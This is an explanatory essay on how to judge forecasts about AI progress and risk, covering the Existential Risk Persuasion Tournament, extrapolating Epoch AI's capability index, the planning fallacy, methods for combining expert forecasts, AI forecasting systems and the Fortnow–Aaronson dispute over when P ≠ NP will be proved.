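The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 partly tested whether people's accuracy on short-range questions can help us choose whose long-range forecasts to trust. Participants answered questions about the next few years and also estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The organisers found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk.

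One camp could still be more likely to be right than the other. Only 38 questions had come due, few of them were about AI, and most participants were about equally accurate, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The questions were also poor at separating the two views. Suppose people who fear catastrophe put the chance of a benchmark result at 60%, and the others put it at 50%. If the result occurs, the odds on the first view rise by a factor of only 60/50, or 1.2. Ten independent results of this kind would multiply the odds by about six, but results in AI are far from independent.

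The experts did better than the superforecasters on the questions about AI itself, and they were also more worried. Their better forecasts are a reason to take them more seriously on how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will be dangerous, which also depends on how well people control it and how governments respond.

Opinions on AI risk still vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts its experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Todd found that company leaders had predicted the previous 18 months of progress more accurately than most forecasters. That is a reason to listen to Amodei about next year's models, but it adds hardly any support for his 25% beyond the arguments behind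 it.

A reader can examine the reasoning behind a forecast for the 2050s and see how widely other experts disagree, but there is no track record yet. The RAND review lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A forecast for 2027 comes due in just over a year, though people may still dispute whether it was right. The AI Futures Project's milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company will ever face exactly that choice, so people will have to infer the answer from whatever companies disclose.

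## Why is timing harder to judge than feasibility, and can forecasts be corrected?

An expert predicting that a technology will become feasible needs to know only that progress will not stop before it works. Predicting the date also requires knowing how much progress is still needed and how fast it will happen. An error in either can make the date wrong, even if the judgement about feasibility is correct.

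### Distance and speed

If progress is steady, time = distance / speed.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so people can compare AI models released years apart. The best score in November 2026 was 174, according to the organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

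Suppose an achievement requires a score of 200, which is 26 points away. At the present pace of 14 points a year, that would take about 1.9 years. If it requires 230 instead, the gap is 56 points and the wait is 4 years. If progress slows to half its present pace, both waits double.

| Score needed | Points to go | Wait at 14 points a year | Wait at 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 26 | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
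| 230 | 56 | 4 years | 8 years |

An expert who knew only that progress would eventually reach 230 would be right about feasibility in all four cases. But the expert could still misjudge the timing, because the longest wait is more than four times the shortest.

The goals of 200 and 230 are invented, because nobody knows what score an AI system would need to replace, say, an office worker. The scale has no natural zero or end point. According to the website Globaia, Epoch AI fixed one 2024 model at 130 and one 2025 model at 150, and only the distance between two scores is meaningful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two with the highest scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an Epoch AI employee, so the goal for that kind of work lies above today's best score, but the test can't show how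 far above.

Even a forecast's starting point is uncertain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. By November the model's overall score was 169, probably because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new models and tests. At 14 points a year, that three-point revision equals about two and a half months of progress, and the six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five.

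The pace of progress can also change. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The best model of April 2024 scores about 128 on the current scale. A forecast extending the old pace from there would have put a score of 174 in early 2030, more than three years too late.

Uncertainty about the speed of progress makes forecast dates too early on average, even when the forecaster has no bias. Suppose progress is equally likely to run at 7 or 21 points a year. A forecaster might use the average, 14, and expect a gain of 56 points to take four years. But the gain would take 8 years at the slower speed and 2.7 at the faster one, an average of 5.3, because slow progress adds more time than fast progress saves.

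### Money, bottlenecks and plans

How soon a technology arrives depends partly on how much people are willing to spend on it. In August 1969, two weeks after the first astronauts returned from the Moon, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed landing people on Mars in 1982. The American government declined to pay for it, so nobody found out whether his engineers could have met the date.

Dates for mathematical proofs now have the same problem. In *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, a page of his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes two ways OpenAI has attacked open problems. For the Navier–Stokes equations, it used about 10,000 AI agents and millions of dollars of computing. For the results it released in October 2026, it gave an ordinary internal model about three hours on each of some 4,000 problems, and the model solved roughly 10% of them. A mathematician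 who knew exactly how hard a problem was could still miss the date by years, because the date also depends on which problems a company chooses and how much it spends.

Bottlenecks cause delay because a project is finished only when its slowest part is. Suppose four teams each build one part of a machine, and each part is equally likely to take one year or three. Each part takes two years on average. But the machine is ready after one year only if all four parts take one year, which has a 1 in 16 chance. Otherwise it takes three years, so the average is about 2.9 years. Forecasters also fail to think of some problems, such as the rare events on the road that have held back driverless cars.

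People underestimate how long their own projects will take even when the work is familiar. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students how long they would need to finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even their estimates of how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged only 49 days.

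Kahneman had made the same mistake. He was in a group writing a school textbook, and its members estimated that they needed about two more years. He then asked a colleague in the group who knew of similar projects how long those had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% of the groups had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Yet he had just estimated about two years for their own book, which took eight.

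Kahneman called the colleague's reasoning about their own chapters and schedule the "inside view", and the comparison with similar projects the "outside view". Armstrong and colleagues note evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in at least some fields, but add that forecasters rarely justify their choice of comparison. This is a serious difficulty for AI forecasts, because comparing human-level AI with earlier software projects gives a very different date from comparing it with fusion power.

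The planning fallacy can explain why company leaders are often late with their own products, but not why AI researchers' predicted dates for important mathematical proofs were decades too late, since hardly any of those researchers were planning to produce one.

### Misreading steady growth

Some forecasts are too late because the forecaster adds a fixed amount for each period when multiplying by a fixed number would be more accurate. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles at regular intervals, its curve on an ordinary chart looks almost flat at first. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same number, the curve becomes a straight line. Epoch AI converts task lengths to logarithms for this reason.

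Suppose the longest software task AI can complete grows from 1.5 hours to 3 hours in four months, and the goal is 2,000 hours, about a working year. A forecaster who assumes the length will grow by 1.5 hours every four months will expect to wait about 440 years. One who assumes it will double every four months will expect to wait just over three years, the time needed for 9.4 doublings. Both forecasts fit the two measurements, so a forecaster needs a longer record to tell which kind of growth is happening.

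Forecasts of percentage scores need another adjustment, because percentages can't keep doubling. A common solution is to double the odds instead. A score of 10% means one success for every nine failures, so doubling the odds gives two successes for every nine failures, or about 18%. The same step raises a score of 90% only to about 95%. Todd reports that he misjudged benchmark growth in his early forecasts, corrected this by the end of 2025, and was more accurate afterwards.

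A straight line on a logarithmic chart can also make forecasters too confident. If every doubling of task length requires twice as much computing, ten doublings require about a thousand times as much, and the trend can continue only if someone pays for that computing.

### When is an expert's intuition reliable?

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau compared studies of different professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters generally judged well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists often did not. He attributed much of the difference to their tasks. Experts do better when a task repeats, when they get feedback, and when they judge things rather than people's behaviour.

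Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman was known for studying experts' mistakes and Klein for studying their successes. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor sign that these conditions hold, since people can feel just as sure when they don't hold.

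AI forecasts meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| | Rain tomorrow | Benchmark scores next year | Year of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patterns | Yes | Often, though the pace can change | Unknown |
| Wait for the answer | One day | About a year | Decades, perhaps |
| Chances to practise | Hundreds a year | Dozens | None so far |
| Clear outcome | Yes | Usually | Open to dispute |

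Feedback on forecasts can arrive so slowly that experts have little chance to learn from it. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Bill Gasarch (2026) describes three forecasts he made over twenty years about when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and OpenAI released a proof that October. He counts the last forecast as "right literally but wrong really" because he had been thinking of a wait of 10 to 20 years.

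Experts get much better practice at judging feasibility than timing. An engineer who tries a new way of training a model may learn within days whether it works, and can do this hundreds of times in a career. That experience helps the engineer recognise a promising method, but hardly helps them guess how many more methods the field will need.

### Correcting and combining forecasts

Multiplying every predicted wait by the same number, the simplest correction, is unlikely to make forecasts more reliable. The delay factors of famous forecasts ranged from 0.2 to more than 6, and Levermore found that stretching the 2016 survey forecasts by even a fifth made them worse. A multiplier could work for one person, or one kind of project, with a long enough record.

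Averaging is more promising. In 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton examined 787 guesses from a competition to judge the weight of an ox. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Averages do well because individual errors partly cancel out:

(average forecast − truth)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three experts predict that a machine will arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2040, and it arrives in 2030. Their errors are 3, 2 and 10 years, so their average squared error is (9 + 4 + 100)/3, or 37.7. The variance, which measures how far the forecasts lie from their own average of 2033, is 28.7. The difference is 9, which is the squared error of the average forecast, since 2033 is three years late. The variance is never negative, so the squared error of the average forecast can't exceed the experts' average squared error.

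Averaging removes only the errors that experts don't share. If every expert's forecast is ten years too late, the average will be too. This is why taking the median helped greatly in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, while the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers in 2024 was still off by decades on mathematics.

An average of forecasts can be too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds different evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Together, the evidence justifies odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. The Good Judgment Project therefore moved its averages toward 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer, and this improved its scores. But if the two forecasters had read the same article, 70% would already be right. People who forecast AI tend to read the same benchmark results, so adjusting their average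 this way is riskier.

### Trends with a measured error

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied 53 technologies whose costs had been falling. They stood at past dates, extended the trend using only earlier data, and compared each forecast with what happened. This gave them thousands of errors, from which they could work out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error is

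*K* × √(τ + τ²/*m*)

Here *K* is the usual size of a year's surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The τ term comes from future surprises, and the τ²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend. With ten past yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.0*K* one year ahead, 4.5*K* ten years ahead and 7.7*K* twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond's fuller version also allows for runs of good or bad years, which make the errors larger.

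The errors in the data matched the model well, so a forecaster can use it to give a justified range instead of a single date. But the method covers only technologies that already exist and have been getting cheaper. It can't give a date for something nobody has built unless somebody knows which point on the trend corresponds to it.

Epoch AI has published a similar range for its index. A straight line through record scores up to June 2026 gave a best score of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. On 9 November, Anthropic released the model that scored 174, which was just inside the range and about five months ahead of the line. If the range is right, about one result in twenty should be above it, so a single result at the edge is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

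Such a range assumes that the trend will continue. Armstrong and colleagues propose checking this assumption by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, would probably still have held, because many competing firms were driving it. Armstrong and colleagues contrast this with the economist Robin Hanson's argument, which uses the dates of the farming and industrial revolutions to predict when the next one will come. A different climate, or a Europe with less coal, could have moved those dates by centuries.

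The index does worse on this check than Moore's law. Its faster growth began around the time of the first reasoning models, which companies might easily have developed a year earlier or later. That is a reason to distrust the estimate of 14 points a year for 2035, though not for 2027.

### Testing the experts first

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give better forecasters more weight. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers, giving a middle estimate for each and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If an expert answers 20 questions well, about one true value should fall below its range, one above, and nine within the range on each side of the middle estimate. The method gives high weight to experts who come close to this pattern with narrow ranges, and can give no weight to those who are far from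 it.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and checked them on the rest. The weighted forecasts beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would happen about one time in a thousand.

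This is good evidence that the method works when the test questions resemble the real ones. Organisers could test AI experts on benchmark scores due next month, but it is unclear whether people who do well on these are also better at forecasting 2045. Short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament gave no basis for preferring one camp's long-range forecasts to the other's.

### AI forecasters

AI forecasting systems can get the practice that people lack, because developers can test them on thousands of questions that resolve within weeks. Whether the best ones now match superforecasters is disputed.

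The case that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions are about the next values of data such as share prices. Others, called market questions, come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 a system from Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. Overall, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that they are equal, because chance could hide a small real difference.

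Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagreed in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts often. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

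Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. When an earlier benchmark run gave GPT-4.5 these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. The Financial Times compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on American interest rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market, whose prices it relied on heavily. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market gave it slightly over 90%. The cut happened, but we can learn little from this success. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.006 when the event happens, and worsens it by 0.15 when it doesn't. The bolder forecast improves the average score only if such events happen more than 96% of the time.

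Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged in July that the best people and the best systems were too close to tell apart. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win that summer's Metaculus Cup. AI systems took the top two places, according to Hindustan Times's *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which it calls a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Good Judgment's claim that professionals were winning Metaculus contests "by a large margin" is therefore out of date, though its objections to ForecastBench still stand.

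These contests are about events within weeks or months, but Astral Codex Ten also asked two AI systems whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. They gave chances of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they are right, since all three probably relied on much the same evidence. But one of the AI forecasts took only five minutes and cost $8, so organisations could get a forecast for each year on hundreds of technology questions and start building the long record that nobody has yet.

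### Is a proof that P differs from NP near?

Two experts in computational complexity, the study of how much computation problems require, disagree about whether somebody will soon prove that P differs from NP.

P is the set of problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check reasonably fast. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Gasarch. Suppose somebody wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it contains only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. If P equals NP, a fast way exists. To prove that they differ, somebody has to show that every possible fast method fails.

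Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P differs from NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96% on 24 November 2026. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI disproved a stronger conjecture, that some problems in NP take exponential time. He then raised it by a point because Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic version of the question that researchers had long treated as a warm-up. He wrote "Who the hell knows?" about whether a proof that P differs from NP would come within a day, a month or a year.

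In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far." Overnight, OpenAI had proved a limit on how fast any method can multiply large matrices, which he had never expected to be much easier than settling P versus NP. His view of the timing changed in a day, although his estimate of the odds that P differs from NP had moved by only a point or two all autumn.

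Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks researchers have no good approach, and that using AI on the problem is like getting many cavemen to work together to reach the Moon.

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree mostly about how far away a solution is and how fast research is moving toward it. Fortnow thinks it is enormously far away. Aaronson has watched progress speed up and has seen AI solve a problem that he had thought was almost as far from being solved. A reader of Fortnow's post objected that AI may soon do centuries of mathematical research in months. If AI works 20 times as fast as mathematicians used to, and Fortnow lives another 25 years, his forecast covers the equivalent of 500 years of research. His comparison with cavemen and the Moon supports his view of the distance better than his view of the timing, because the cavemen's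 descendants did eventually get there.

An outsider who can't check the mathematics can still check some of the reasons given for a forecast. Fortnow made the same forecast in June, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). He argued that a "huge chasm" separated the problem AI had just solved from the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved two of those within six months. He also complained that AI could not give him a computer-checked proof of even a trivial fact about complexity, but by November AI companies were publishing computer-checked proofs of major results in the field. He kept his forecast even though two of his reasons for it no longer held.

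His main reason is that nobody knows how to reason about all fast methods at once. Turing's proof about the halting problem also covers infinitely many programs, as a reader pointed out in June, so the infinite number of methods can't by itself explain the difficulty. But Turing's proof sets no time limit, and ruling out only the fast methods is much harder. Fortnow notes that diagonalisation, the trick in Turing's proof, provably can't settle P versus NP by itself. The new proofs about VP and VNP appear to combine it with a difficult step that compresses the problem. Aaronson can't yet explain how they get round the algebraic version of the limit on diagonalisation.

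Aaronson's evidence has weaknesses too. In October, OpenAI's model failed to solve P versus NP and some easier related problems. Aaronson took this as a sign that they really are hard, but such failures can quickly go out of date. The Riemann hypothesis was also missing from the October results. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner asked him whether an AI proof of it was still several years away. He advised against being sure, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. He changed his mind about P and NP in the same week as the proof, when it would have been easy to give the latest results too much weight.

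The experts' agreement that P differs from NP is good evidence, but weaker than two independent opinions would be, because they have studied the same results. They disagree about when a proof will come, so an outsider has reason to keep a wide range of dates. The forecast that a proof is "not far" has no deadline, so another year without one will never clearly refute it. A proof would refute Fortnow's forecast that none will come in his lifetime, but nothing can confirm that forecast while he is alive.

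An outsider could turn both opinions into probabilities. Neither man has given a figure, but suppose that "not far" means a 60% chance of a proof by the end of 2028, and that Fortnow's view means 2%. An outsider who trusts them equally should put the chance of a proof by then at 31%. If 2028 ends without a proof, the weight on Fortnow's view should rise from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.40), or 71%.

Fortnow's estimate of the distance to a solution may be tested before P and NP is settled. In June, he named two problems that he thought should be vastly easier, and predicted that people would fail at those as well. One is to show that computers can do without random choices and take only moderately longer. The other is to show that no method solves SAT, a standard problem in NP, in time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Neither is among the autumn results that Aaronson describes.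 If AI solves one of them, an outsider should give less weight to Fortnow's estimate.
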